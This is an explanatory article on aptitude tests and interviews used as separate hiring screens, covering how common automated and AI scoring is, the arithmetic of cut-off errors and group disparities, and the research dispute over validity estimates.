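# Aptitude tests and interviews as separate hiring screens: measurement error, group disparities and automated scoring

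## Tests, interviews and automated screens in hiring

Personnel selection is the process of deciding which applicants to hire. Employers with many applicants usually do this in steps, and any step that rejects some applicants and lets the rest continue is a screen. Aptitude tests and interviews are both screens. An aptitude test, which psychologists also call a cognitive ability test, is a standardized test of reasoning or learning ability. Many employers use the two screens in sequence, so an applicant must pass the test to get an interview and pass the interview to get an offer. Software now marks many of the tests and scores some of the interviews, and at some companies it also conducts the interviews.

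Employers use both aptitude tests and interviews to predict how well an applicant would do the job. These predictions are imperfect, and an applicant who faces both screens can be rejected at either. Error rates may also differ between groups, e.g., between men and women or between younger and older applicants.

Screening appeals to employers largely because they receive so many applications. Graduate employers in Britain received 38 applications per vacancy two decades ago, 86 a decade later and 140 by March 2026, according to *How employers are actually managing record applications* (2026) from the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British membership body. Few employers can interview 140 people for one post, so most applicants have to be screened out before the interview stage.

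### One applicant's route to an offer

In ISE's *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025), 124 employers reported which selection methods they used in the 2024/25 season and at what stage. Their answers give a fair picture of the usual order of these methods, at least for UK graduate jobs.

Of the large companies that recruit students for trainee posts, 95% have applicants fill in an online form and 44% screen CVs. The form may open with what recruiters call "kill questions", yes-or-no items on matters such as the right to work in the UK, and software filters out anyone who gives the wrong answer. Software can also score CVs and written answers for skills, and rank the applicants. *Recruitment rewired* (2026) describes both practices in its *Key findings* chapter. For that report, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers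 between March 2025 and January 2026.

If she gets through, she receives a link to an online test. Numerical reasoning tests are the most common aptitude tests in the ISE survey, where 40% of employers use them, most at the first assessment stage after the application. A program marks such a test without AI, by counting the correct answers and comparing the total with a cut-off score, below which the employer rejects the applicant. Other employers use games, and software infers an applicant's skills or suitability for the role from how she plays.

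The applicant's next step may well be an asynchronous interview, in which she records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Fifty-two percent of the employers use one, most often at the second assessment stage. A recruiter may watch the recording, or software may transcribe it and score the text for particular competencies. Software may also evaluate her language and tone to predict her personality type. The ICO found employers doing each of these things, but saw no case of AI processing biometric data, such as to detect emotion in a face.

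A newer practice is to have an AI system conduct the interview. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported a poll in which some companies said they allowed this. A résumé-writing service ran the poll, so it is decent evidence that the practice exists but not a reliable measure of how common it is.

At the final stage, 53% of employers hold face-to-face interviews and 52% run face-to-face assessment centres, where applicants spend several hours on interviews, group tasks and presentations. If our student does well at this stage, she gets an offer.

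Ranking CVs, marking tests, scoring recordings and conducting interviews are different tasks, and software can do one well and another badly. In their review of recruitment software, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) therefore object to treating every such output as one "AI match score". They argue that the decisions differ in their inputs and in the consequences of a mistake, and that the fact that a system helps a recruiter does not show that it can make a valid hiring decision.

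### How common automated screening is

SHRM, an American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), although the report's methodology note gives the number as 1,722. Some 39% reported AI in their organisation's HR function, and 27% reported it in recruiting. The 27% overstates the use of AI for screening, because it includes employers that use AI only to schedule interviews or place job advertisements. It also leaves out tests that ordinary software marks with a fixed key, so it does not cover all automated screening.

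SHRM found that 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applicants who encounter an AI tool is probably higher than the share of employers who use one.

The British survey addresses the question more directly, because ISE asked about each method separately and distinguished automation from AI. ISE defined automation as software that applies preset rules, such as rejecting everyone below a benchmark, and AI as software that learns from data how to rank or score more complicated material, such as video answers.

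| Method | Employers using it | Automation alone | AI alone | People and software | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | 44% | 2% | 0% | 5% | 94% |
| Numerical reasoning test | 40% | 57% | 0% | 19% | 24% |
| Verbal reasoning test | 25% | 49% | 0% | 20% | 32% |
| Game-based assessment | 15% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| Recorded interview | 52% | 3% | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| Face-to-face interview | 66% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

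The last four columns show how employers who use a method carry it out, and some rows are based on few answers. Game-based assessment is the only method in which AI alone has a noticeable share, but only about 19 of the 124 employers (15%) use it, and about three of those (15%) rely on AI alone. The numbers for aptitude tests and recorded interviews are more reliable. Around half of the employers who set reasoning tests leave them entirely to rule-based software, while nearly three quarters of those who use recorded interviews say that people do all the assessing.

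That last figure relies on employers' own descriptions, which there is some reason to doubt. According to the ICO, many employers that automate part of their recruitment are probably letting software make decisions alone, though some of them regard the tool as support for a human decision. The doubt is greatest for rejections. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles, and a recruiter who spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours. A person might look closely at the applicants near the top of a ranking and approve the rejection of the rest without reading their applications. However, the employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO gives no adoption rate.

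All these figures may already be slightly low. In the 2025 survey, 62% of employers expected to use AI in recruitment, and 70% expected to automate more of their selection within five years. By October 2026, ISE (2026) was reporting that record applications and applicants' misuse of AI were disrupting recruitment. But Claire Tyler, head of insights at ISE, judged that AI was transforming recruitment faster than employers were adopting it.

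### Cut-offs, separate screens and composite scores

A standardized test gives every applicant the same questions, or questions of matched difficulty, under the same conditions and with the same marking key. A numerical item might show sales figures for five regions and ask which region grew fastest. Interviews vary more. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a set scale, often with a written description of what a weak or strong answer contains. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses questions during the conversation and forms a general impression at the end. Many interviews fall between the two. Asynchronous interviews almost have to use fixed questions, but they are not fully structured if the recruiter judges the recordings by general impression instead of scoring each answer on a set scale.

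However applicants are scored, the employer has to turn the scores into decisions. It may set a cut-off in advance, e.g., 50 out of 100, or take the best 30 applicants, in which case the cut-off is the thirtieth applicant's score. Sometimes it is unclear whether a cut-off exists. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes an employer whose chat-based assessment rated each applicant green, amber or red. A red rating did not formally mean rejection, but the employer did not track how often red-rated applicants were hired. If they almost never were, the red rating was in practice a cut-off.

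An employer can combine two scores in two basic ways. It can use separate screens, which the research literature calls multiple-hurdle selection, and require applicants to pass each cut-off in turn. It can instead use a composite score, applying one cut-off to a weighted sum of the two scores, so that a high score on one can offset a low score on the other.

Choosing between separate cut-offs and a combined score can change who gets hired even when the scores stay the same. Suppose Amira scores 45 on the test and 85 in the interview, while Ben scores 55 on both. With separate cut-offs of 50, Amira fails and Ben passes. With an equally weighted average and a cut-off of 60, Amira passes with 65 and Ben fails with 55. In practice, an employer using separate screens would never learn of Amira's 85, because she would be rejected before the interview. Separate screens also cost less, because the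 employer interviews only the people who pass the test, while a combined score requires interviewing everyone.

### False rejections and false acceptances

A screen can make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection turns away an applicant who would have done the job well, and a false acceptance passes one who would not have. The invented figures below show both mistakes for 100 applicants, of whom 40 would do the job well and 30 pass the screen.

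| | Would do the job well | Would not do the job well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 18 | 12 (false acceptances) | 30 |
| Rejected | 22 (false rejections) | 48 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The screen is useful. It fills 18 of the 30 places with capable people, while random selection would fill about 12 on average. Yet it rejects 22 of the 40 capable applicants. Even a perfect screen would reject ten of them, because there are only 30 places, but the other twelve lose their places to people who would do the job worse.

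The employer will see only one of the two mistakes. Unsuitable hires will show up in missed targets or early departures, but the 22 suitable applicants it rejected will work elsewhere, and its records won't show them as a loss. The division between people who do the job well and those who don't is also less reliable than the table suggests, since it usually depends on a supervisor's rating.

Two numbers describe how good a screen is. Validity here means the correlation between screening scores and later job performance, where 0 means the score is no guide to performance and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a screen with a validity of a little over 0.4 would produce roughly the table above. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, also measured from 0 to 1. A test has high reliability if the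 same people would come out in nearly the same order on two equivalent versions of it. High reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, a tape measure gives very reliable heights, but height does not predict how well someone will perform as an accountant.

### Group differences and the three meanings of "bias"

Two further measures compare groups of applicants. The standardized gap, written *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If one group averages 52 on a test and another 47, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. The impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 40% of one group pass and 30% of another, the ratio is 0.75. A substantially lower pass rate for a protected group is called adverse impact. An impact ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign of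 adverse impact, but it does not prove unlawful discrimination.

People use "bias" to mean at least three different things, which makes arguments about hiring harder to follow. Sometimes they mean random error, as when an interviewer gives an answer 3 out of 5 on Monday morning but would have given it 4 on Tuesday, or an applicant sleeps badly before the test. This can feel much like bias to an applicant who loses a point, but statisticians would not call it that, because it raises scores as often as it lowers them and favours no group.

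In a stricter sense, bias is systematic error against a group, whose members score lower than other people who would do the job equally well. The ICO gives the example of a tool that was trained on records of a company's past successful hires, all men in their mid- to late 40s. Such a tool may consistently give women and younger men lower scores for reasons unrelated to the work.

The word can also refer to unequal outcomes, meaning pass rates that differ between groups for any reason. Unequal outcomes do not establish systematic error. A fluency test for interpreters may score everyone correctly and still pass more people from one group because more of them speak the language. Systematic error can also exist when outcomes are equal, since a test that marks down the stronger of two groups can leave both with the same pass rate. A lottery would have no systematic error and, over many draws,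 equal pass rates, but as a way of choosing staff it would consist entirely of random error.

The ICO notes that these tools are commonly marketed as "less biased" than a human recruiter, but testing that claim requires separating random error from systematic error. A program that always gives the same answer the same score removes one source of random error, but it may reproduce a systematic error just as consistently. In the ISE survey, 67% of employers named potential bias in AI decisions as a drawback, but fewer employers seem to have looked for it in their own results. Many of those that spoke to the ICO had not fully assessed whether their automated screens led to biased or discriminatory outcomes, and only a few reviewed outcomes regularly.

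## How one cut-off score misclassifies applicants

Every test score contains some random error, so an applicant whose ability lies close to the cut-off can pass or fail by luck. Employers also make mistakes because even an exact measure of reasoning ability predicts job performance only loosely. Both kinds of error are easiest to calculate for a single screen and a single pool of applicants.

### Random error around the cut-off

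Psychologists usually model a test result as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get over very many equivalent versions of the test if practice and fatigue had no effect. The error is whatever moves a single result away from that average, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. The errors would cancel out over many sittings, but a job applicant normally takes the test only once.

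The word "true" is a little misleading, as Harvill (1991) points out in *Standard Error of Measurement*. Anything that shifts a person's score in the same direction every time counts as part of the true score. If a numerical test consists of long written problems, a slow reader loses points on every version, so her true score is low even if her arithmetic is excellent.

The standard error of measurement gives the typical size of the random part, in points:

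standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose the standard deviation (SD) of the applicants' scores is 10 and the test has a reliability of 0.80, which the US Department of Labor rated as "good" in its 1999 testing guide for employers. The standard error is then 10 × √0.20, or about 4.5 points. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of a person's results would fall within 4.5 points of her true score, and about 95% within 9 points.

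Suppose the cut-off is 50 and an applicant's true score is 53. She fails if measurement error lowers her score by more than 3 points, which is about 0.67 standard errors. About a quarter of a bell curve lies below that point, so she fails about one time in four. Similarly, an applicant with a true score of 47 passes about one time in four.

| Distance of true score from cut-off | Chance of the wrong result, reliability 0.80 | Chance of the wrong result, reliability 0.90 |
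|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41% | 38% |
| 3 points | 25% | 17% |
| 5 points | 13% | 6% |
| 10 points | 1% | under 0.1% |

A test manual often prints one standard error for the whole test, and that figure may be wrong at the cut-off. Harvill cites research in which the error, counted in questions, was largest in the middle of the score range and often more than twice as large there as at its smallest. The figure also depends on how the publisher measured reliability. One common method measures how consistently people answer the questions within a single sitting, so it misses day-to-day changes in their performance. Reliability across two sittings six months apart is usually lower, so the standard error calculated from it is larger.

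Longer tests have less error relative to their length. By Harvill's rule of thumb, the standard error on a moderately difficult test is about 0.45 times the square root of the number of questions. That is 2 questions (10% of the marks) on a 20-question test and 4 questions (5%) on an 80-question test.

In practice the employer has the opposite problem, because it knows the observed score and has to guess the true one. The best guess lies closer to the average than the observed score does:

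estimated true score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

Suppose the average is 50, the reliability is still 0.80, and the employer sets a demanding cut-off of 60. An applicant who scores 62 has an estimated true score of 50 + 0.80 × 12, or 59.6. She passed by two points, but the chance that her true score is 60 or more is only about 46%, because far more applicants have true scores a little below 60 than a little above it. More people therefore score 62 through good luck than through bad luck.

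Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, showed that reliability and the share of applicants accepted are enough to estimate how many mistakes a cut-off makes across a whole pool, if true scores and errors both follow bell curves. With a reliability of 0.80 and half of the applicants accepted, about 15% of those accepted have true scores in the lower half. The share of acceptances that are mistaken rises as reliability falls and selection becomes stricter. Their main example is research funding at the US National Institutes of Health, which funded 18% of proposals. A single reviewer's rating had a reliability of only 0.34, and each proposal had just under three reviewers on average. They estimated that about 40% of the funded proposals were not among the best 18%. The same calculation applies to an employer that ranks applicants on the ratings of two or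 three interviewers.

These are minimum figures, because the calculation assumes that the scores measure exactly the quality the employer wants. Most of the misclassified applicants are close to the cut-off, where swapping one applicant for another makes relatively little difference. Neither point holds when the aim is to predict job performance.

### How random error weakens a correlation

Random error makes two things look less related than they are, because it adds variation that has nothing to do with either of them. Statisticians call this attenuation, and the formula is:

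observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the performance measure)

Suppose true reasoning ability correlates 0.50 with true job performance, the test has a reliability of 0.80, and supervisors' performance ratings have a reliability of 0.60. The correlation between test scores and ratings in the company's records would then be 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.35.

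Researchers usually correct the observed correlation for error in the ratings but not for error in the test. The employer has to decide using the actual test score, lucky guesses included, so error in the test makes it less useful. Error in the ratings arises after the hiring decision and does not change how well anyone works. To correct for it, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which raises the correlation in the example from 0.35 to about 0.45.

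Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, report average validities of 0.31 for aptitude tests and 0.42 for structured interviews, based on the combined results of many earlier studies. Both figures are already corrected for measurement error in job performance, assuming its measures have a reliability of 0.60. If that were the only correction, the observed correlations would be about 0.24 and 0.33.

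Estimates of validity depend considerably on the assumed reliability of the performance measures. Newer evidence put that reliability at 0.46 for managers and 0.61 for other staff. Employers use assessment centres mostly for managerial jobs, so Sackett and colleagues switched to the lower figure for them. That change alone raised the estimated validity of assessment centres from 0.29 to 0.33.

A validity of 0.31 already reflects the random error in the test itself. The error rates calculated from it therefore include cases like the applicant with a true score of 53 who misses the cut-off by chance, and adding those cases separately would count them twice.

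### From validity to error rates

Counting mistakes requires a line between good and poor job performance. An applicant is called qualified here if she would perform above that line. In the simplest case, half of the applicants are qualified and the employer accepts half.

If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a little geometry gives the answer. Plot each applicant as a point, with the test score along one axis and, along the other, the part of performance that the score cannot predict. With both in standard units, the points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. The accepted applicants fill one half of the cloud and the qualified applicants fill another half, tilted relative to the first. If the validity is 0, the two halves overlap in a quarter circle of 90 degrees. Each increase in validity turns them towards each other, and the overlap grows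 to 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is *r*, the validity. The accepted half spans 180 degrees, so the calculation is:

qualified share of those accepted = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Arcsin *r* is the angle whose sine is *r*, here in radians. When *r* is 0.31, the angle is about 18 degrees. The overlap is 108 degrees, which is 60% of 180.

| Validity | Qualified share of those accepted | False acceptances per 1,000 applicants | False rejections per 1,000 applicants |
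|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 50% | 250 | 250 |
| 0.31 | 60% | 200 | 200 |
| 0.42 | 64% | 181 | 181 |
| 1 (perfect prediction) | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A screen with a validity of 0.31 makes a fifth fewer mistakes than a lottery, and one with a validity of 0.42 makes just over a quarter fewer. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer estimate of 0.23 for aptitude tests. If that estimate is correct, 57% of the applicants who pass the test are qualified.

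The Department of Labor's guide calls a validity above 0.35 "very beneficial" and notes that validities rarely exceed 0.40. At 0.35, about 39% of the people accepted would still be unqualified. The guide warns that employers cannot completely avoid "selection errors" of either kind, but says that tests lead to better decisions on average than simple observation or random choice.

The mistakes are also no longer confined to borderline cases. With a validity of 0.31 and half of the applicants accepted, an applicant who would perform one standard deviation above average, better than about 84% of the pool, has a 37% chance of rejection. With a validity of 0.42, the chance is 32%. Random error almost never causes someone whose true test score is one standard deviation above the cut-off to fail, but many strong future employees do not have true scores that high.

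### Other base rates and stricter cut-offs

Employers rarely accept half of their applicants. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for the general case. The Taylor–Russell tables are still a standard way to turn a validity into a success rate. They also use the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who are qualified, and the selection ratio, which is the share the employer accepts.

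The success ratio is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. To calculate it, Taylor and Russell assumed that scores and performance follow a joint bell curve. The ratio is the share of all applicants above both the test cut-off and the performance line, divided by the share above the test cut-off. The arcsin rule is the special case in which the cut-off and the performance line are both at the average.

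*Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for these calculations, includes an example with a strict cut-off. Half of the applicants are qualified, the validity is 0.35, and the employer accepts the 20% who score at least 0.84 standard deviations above the average. About 13.9% of all applicants are both above the cut-off and qualified, so about 70% of those accepted are qualified (13.9 / 20), a figure called the success ratio.

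Of 1,000 applicants, 500 are qualified, and the employer has 200 places. It accepts 139 qualified people and 61 unqualified ones, and rejects the other 361 qualified applicants, a false rejection rate of 72%. Even a perfect test would reject 300 qualified people because there are too few places. With the average validities from Sackett and colleagues, the share of accepted applicants who are qualified would be 67% for aptitude tests and 74% for structured interviews at this cut-off.

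The base rate matters as much as the cut-off. The next table gives the success ratio for nine combinations of base rate and cut-off, with the validity still at 0.35.

| Base rate | Employer accepts 50% | Employer accepts 20% | Employer accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% qualified | 28% | 36% | 45% |
| 50% qualified | 61% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% qualified | 88% | 92% | 95% |

The same test can therefore look excellent or poor depending on how many applicants could do the job. If 80% could, 92% of those accepted at a 20% selection ratio will do well, but 80% would have done well without the test. If only 20% could, the test nearly doubles the success ratio, but most of those accepted are still unqualified.

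Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, use this dependence to criticise judging tests by correlations alone. They discuss the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and want testers to report misclassification rates instead, which is sensible advice for employers too. They also conclude that the GRE often leads to more wrong decisions than random admission would. In the Taylor–Russell model, this can happen only if random admission takes a different number of applicants, because a test with any positive validity makes fewer mistakes than a lottery for the same number of places. For example, if 80% of applicants are qualified and a university admits 20% on a test with a validity of 0.35, about 63% of its decisions are wrong in the sense used here, mostly because there are too few places for the qualified applicants. Tossing a coin for each applicant would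 be wrong only 50% of the time, but it would also admit half of them.

All of these percentages are long-run averages. An employer that hires ten people at a success ratio of 70% has about a 15% chance that five or fewer of them are qualified, so one good or bad year is weak evidence about the test. The percentages also assume that scores follow a bell curve, but real scores can be lopsided or bunched near the top.

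### Moving the cut-off

An employer that is unhappy with its false acceptances can raise the cut-off, and one that worries about lost talent can lower it. Neither change makes the test any better at telling people apart. With a base rate of 50% and a validity of 0.35, the results for 1,000 applicants are:

| Accepted | Qualified and accepted | False acceptances | False rejections | All mistakes |
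|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 439 | 361 | 61 | 422 |
| 500 | 307 | 193 | 193 | 386 |
| 200 | 139 | 61 | 361 | 422 |
| 50 | 39 | 11 | 461 | 472 |

Cutting the number of places from 500 to 200 removes 132 false acceptances but adds 168 false rejections. With these figures, the total number of errors is lowest at 500 places, where an applicant exactly at the cut-off has an even chance of being qualified. But the total is a useful guide only if both kinds of error are equally serious, and they usually aren't. The Department of Labor contrasts low-skilled jobs that attract few applicants, where an employer can tolerate a weaker test, with jobs in which a mistake could be dangerous. For the second kind of job, a high cut-off may be justified even if it causes many false rejections.

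Random error alone creates the same trade-off. In one of Harvill's examples, a school programme is meant for children with a true IQ of at least 130, and the test's standard error is 6 points. With a cut-off of 126, a child with a true score of 130 fails 25% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 120 reduces that to 5%, but it also raises the chance that a child with a true score of 120 passes from 16% to 50%.

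Employers seldom see their false rejections, because rejected applicants have no performance record. As *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains, selection also hides the base rate, because employers observe success only among the applicants they accepted, and that success rate is higher than the base rate if the selection works at all.

Suppose a company accepts 200 of 1,000 applicants and 70% of them do well. If half of the applicants were qualified and the test has a validity of 0.35, the company rejected about 360 qualified people. If 70% were qualified and the test has no validity, it rejected 560. The company's hiring records would look the same in both cases. *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors* (Waller, 2023) describes software that can calculate any one of the base rate, selection ratio, validity and success ratio, but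 it needs the other three, and this company knows only the selection ratio and success ratio.

An employer could learn more about the good applicants it rejects by hiring some people from below the cut-off and following their work, though it would expect these hires to do worse. Without such evidence, complaints about bad hires will tend to push the cut-off up, because managers never meet the good applicants who were rejected and so can't complain about losing them.

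### What a second test can repair

Retesting reduces random error. If an applicant takes two equivalent versions of a test and the employer averages the results, the errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the new reliability:

reliability of an average of *k* scores = *k* × reliability / (1 + (*k* − 1) × reliability)

Averaging the scores from two sittings raises reliability from 0.80 to 0.89 and cuts the standard error from 4.5 points to 3.2. The applicant with a true score of 53 then fails 17% of the time instead of 25%. The same formula applies to averaging several interviewers' ratings, provided that their errors are independent.

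Letting applicants who fail try again and counting their better result has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off, though many people would think it fair. If practice makes no difference, the applicant with a true score of 53 then passes 94% of the time, but one with a true score of 47 passes 44% of the time instead of 25%. Averaging the two results avoids this. An employer can save money by retesting only the applicants who scored near the cut-off, since random error seldom changes the result for anyone else.

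Retaking the test will not help the slow reader whose arithmetic is excellent. Her disadvantage is the same each time, so averaging her scores does not remove it, and a second result may make the employer more confident in the wrong conclusion. A more reliable test also does little to strengthen the weak link between test scores and job performance. If an employer could remove all random error from the scores of an aptitude test with a reliability of 0.80 and a validity of 0.31, the validity would rise to about 0.35. With half of the applicants qualified and half accepted, the qualified share of those accepted would rise from 60% to 61%.

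## What aptitude tests and interviews measure and how well they predict job performance

The error rates of a cut-off depend mostly on the validity of the scores, and psychologists disagree about how valid aptitude tests are. Sackett and colleagues estimate an average validity of 0.31 for aptitude tests and 0.42 for structured interviews, well below the 1998 standard estimate of 0.51 for both. For aptitude tests, estimates from studies done this century are even lower. Some of the drop comes from newer data, and some from a change in statistical method that several researchers still reject.

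### What a test score contains

Most aptitude tests use a few kinds of question, such as number problems, short passages with true-or-false statements, and patterns of shapes. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the others, and psychologists use the term "general mental ability" for what the questions have in common. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, uses a common definition that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. On this view, a test measures the ability a person has developed by the day of the test, not inborn talent. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* similarly treats such tests as measures of "acquired knowledge and skill".

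Aptitude test scores also depend on practice, speed and reading fluency. An applicant who has already taken five employers' tests spends no time working out what a question requires. Time limits favor people who work quickly, and wordy questions favor people who read the language of the test fluently. Whether these effects count as errors depends on the job. A newspaper sub-editor has to read quickly, but a laboratory technician may rarely need to.

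Some types of aptitude test predict job performance better than others. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) report that the validity of reasoning tests for predicting supervisors' ratings was 0.31 for number-based tests, 0.23 for verbal tests and 0.17 for nonverbal tests. A nonverbal test made of shape puzzles may therefore predict performance less well than an employer would expect from the average for aptitude tests.

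### What interviewers rate

Employers use interviews to assess almost any quality. *Personnel Selection*, a set of university course notes, summarises a 2001 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of others) of what interviewers score. Of the qualities they rated, 35% were personality traits, 28% social skills, 16% mental abilities and 10% knowledge and skills. Highly structured interviews focused more on job knowledge, applied mental and social skills, and fit with the organisation. Loosely structured ones focused more on general mental ability, education, some personality traits and physical attributes. Hough and Oswald (2023) cite the same meta-analysis in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* to argue that structured interviews predict better partly because they cover what the job requires, as well as because every applicant gets the same questions.

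Interviewers may not be measuring the qualities named on their score sheets. *What do structured selection interviews really measure* (2004) examined two interviews in which candidates for customer service manager jobs described their past behaviour. Ratings of different qualities correlated more strongly than separate ratings of the same quality did. Scores for personality, integrity and customer service were also largely unrelated to established written measures. A high integrity score may mostly reflect how good the candidate's answer sounded, although interviews like these can still predict performance.

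Almost every interview score partly reflects how well the candidate talks. Huffcutt and Murphy (2023), in *Structured interviews*, imagine two candidates for a tax accountant job, one technically excellent but seemingly distant, the other livelier but less capable. The livelier candidate may well score higher, even if the other would do more for the firm in the long run. For a sales job, it would be reasonable to reward the livelier manner. Candidates also deliberately present themselves in a favourable light, known as impression management, and Huffcutt and Murphy cite evidence that this is common and effective even in structured interviews.

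Interview answers also depend on memory. To answer a question about dealing with an angry client, a candidate has to quickly understand what the interviewer wants, think of examples, choose the best one, recall the details and turn them into a story. People can hold only about four things in working memory at once. Someone who dealt with angry clients every week will find an example more easily than someone equally capable who rarely did.

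Interviewers also introduce errors. Some mark more harshly than others. A strong first answer can raise the marks for later ones, especially if the interviewer scores everything at the end. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one good impression spreads to unrelated judgements. Kulikowski lists it with confirmation bias and prejudice among the reasons why a standardized test may treat applicants more fairly than an interview, structured or not.

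### How far interviewers agree

Two interviewers can easily reach different conclusions about the same applicant. Panel members hear the same answers, so their scores differ only because they judge those answers differently. Interviewers who see the applicant separately may also hear different examples or meet her on a bad day. Agreement within a panel therefore makes an interview look more reliable than it is. Researchers have consistently found structured interviews more reliable than unstructured ones, as one would expect when interviewers ask the same questions and use the same scoring scale.

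Agreement between interviewers limits the validity of their scores, because a score's correlation with job performance cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If the scores of separate interviewers correlate 0.36, a single interviewer's score cannot have a validity above 0.60. An interview with a validity of 0.66, which some structured interviews reach, must have a reliability of at least 0.44. High agreement does not guarantee high validity, because two interviewers can both mistake a charming applicant for a competent one.

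### The estimates side by side

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary of validity estimates became the standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations by 2023. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the earlier meta-analyses and lowered most of the estimates.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) | Range covering about 80% of settings |
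|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Aptitude test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

A job knowledge test covers the facts and procedures of a particular job, and a work sample test has the applicant do part of the work.

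Unstructured interviews now look much worse than structured ones. A 1994 meta-analysis cited by Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) put the validity of structured interviews at 0.44 and that of unstructured ones at 0.33, a difference of 0.11. In the 2022 figures the difference is 0.23.

The estimate for aptitude tests is even lower in recent data. Schmidt and Hunter relied on studies that are now more than 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation is 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. The 0.23 that Sackett and colleagues cite comes from an earlier conference version of the paper.

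### Why the numbers fell

Most of the difference between the 1998 and 2022 figures for aptitude tests comes from how researchers handled range restriction. Range restriction weakens a correlation when researchers calculate it only on people an employer has already selected.

Suppose a test has a validity of 0.31 among all applicants, and an employer hires the top half by test score alone. The new employees have fairly similar scores, with a standard deviation about 40% smaller than that of the applicants. Differences in their performance therefore depend more on other things, and the correlation among them is only about 0.19. A researcher who knows both standard deviations can reverse the effect:

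corrected correlation = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among employees, and *U* is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees'. With *r* at 0.19 and *U* at 1.66, the formula gives 0.31 again.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to the values of *U* that earlier researchers put into it. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later compare their scores with their performance. In a concurrent study, they test current employees. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent, and researchers cannot calculate *U* from them because they include no applicants. Earlier researchers usually applied the average *U* from predictive studies to all the studies.

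That average is too large for most concurrent studies. In a predictive study, the employer has often used the test itself to choose its staff, which directly narrows the range of their scores. In a concurrent study, it chose them by other means, such as CVs and interviews, so their scores are narrower only to the extent that the test correlates with those means. If that correlation is 0.50 and the company hired the top half of its applicants, the standard deviation of test scores falls by about 8%. If the correlation is 0.70 and the company hired one applicant in ten, the fall is about 23%, but Sackett and colleagues think such conditions are uncommon. Where they had no sound basis for a value of *U*, they made no correction and accepted that the result might be slightly too low.

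Hunter had calculated the correction for aptitude tests differently, using studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which US employment offices gave to jobseekers to help match them with jobs. He had no standard deviation for applicants, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs and used the standard deviation of their scores. It was about 50% larger than the average standard deviation within a single study, which made *U* about 1.5. The 0.31 from Sackett and colleagues includes no correction for range restriction.

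The two figures also cover different jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while Sackett and colleagues combined jobs at all levels of complexity. Kulikowski says this means the figures can't be fairly compared.

### The dispute over the corrections

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, argue that not correcting for range restriction is itself a strong assumption. Employers dismiss weak staff and promote strong ones, and some of the best candidates turn down offers, all of which narrows the range of scores even when no one records it. Earlier research that Sackett co-wrote found that scores vary only about 10% less among applicants for a particular job than among applicants across all jobs. Ones and Viswesvaran would therefore rather use the workforce figure for score variation, reduced by 10%,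 than assume no restriction.

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, favour a similar adjustment but want the workforce figure to come from applicants, not employees. They also point out that the traditional formulas assume a composite score, so those formulas do not directly apply to employers that use separate screens. As more employers adopt separate screens, estimating validity from their records will become harder.

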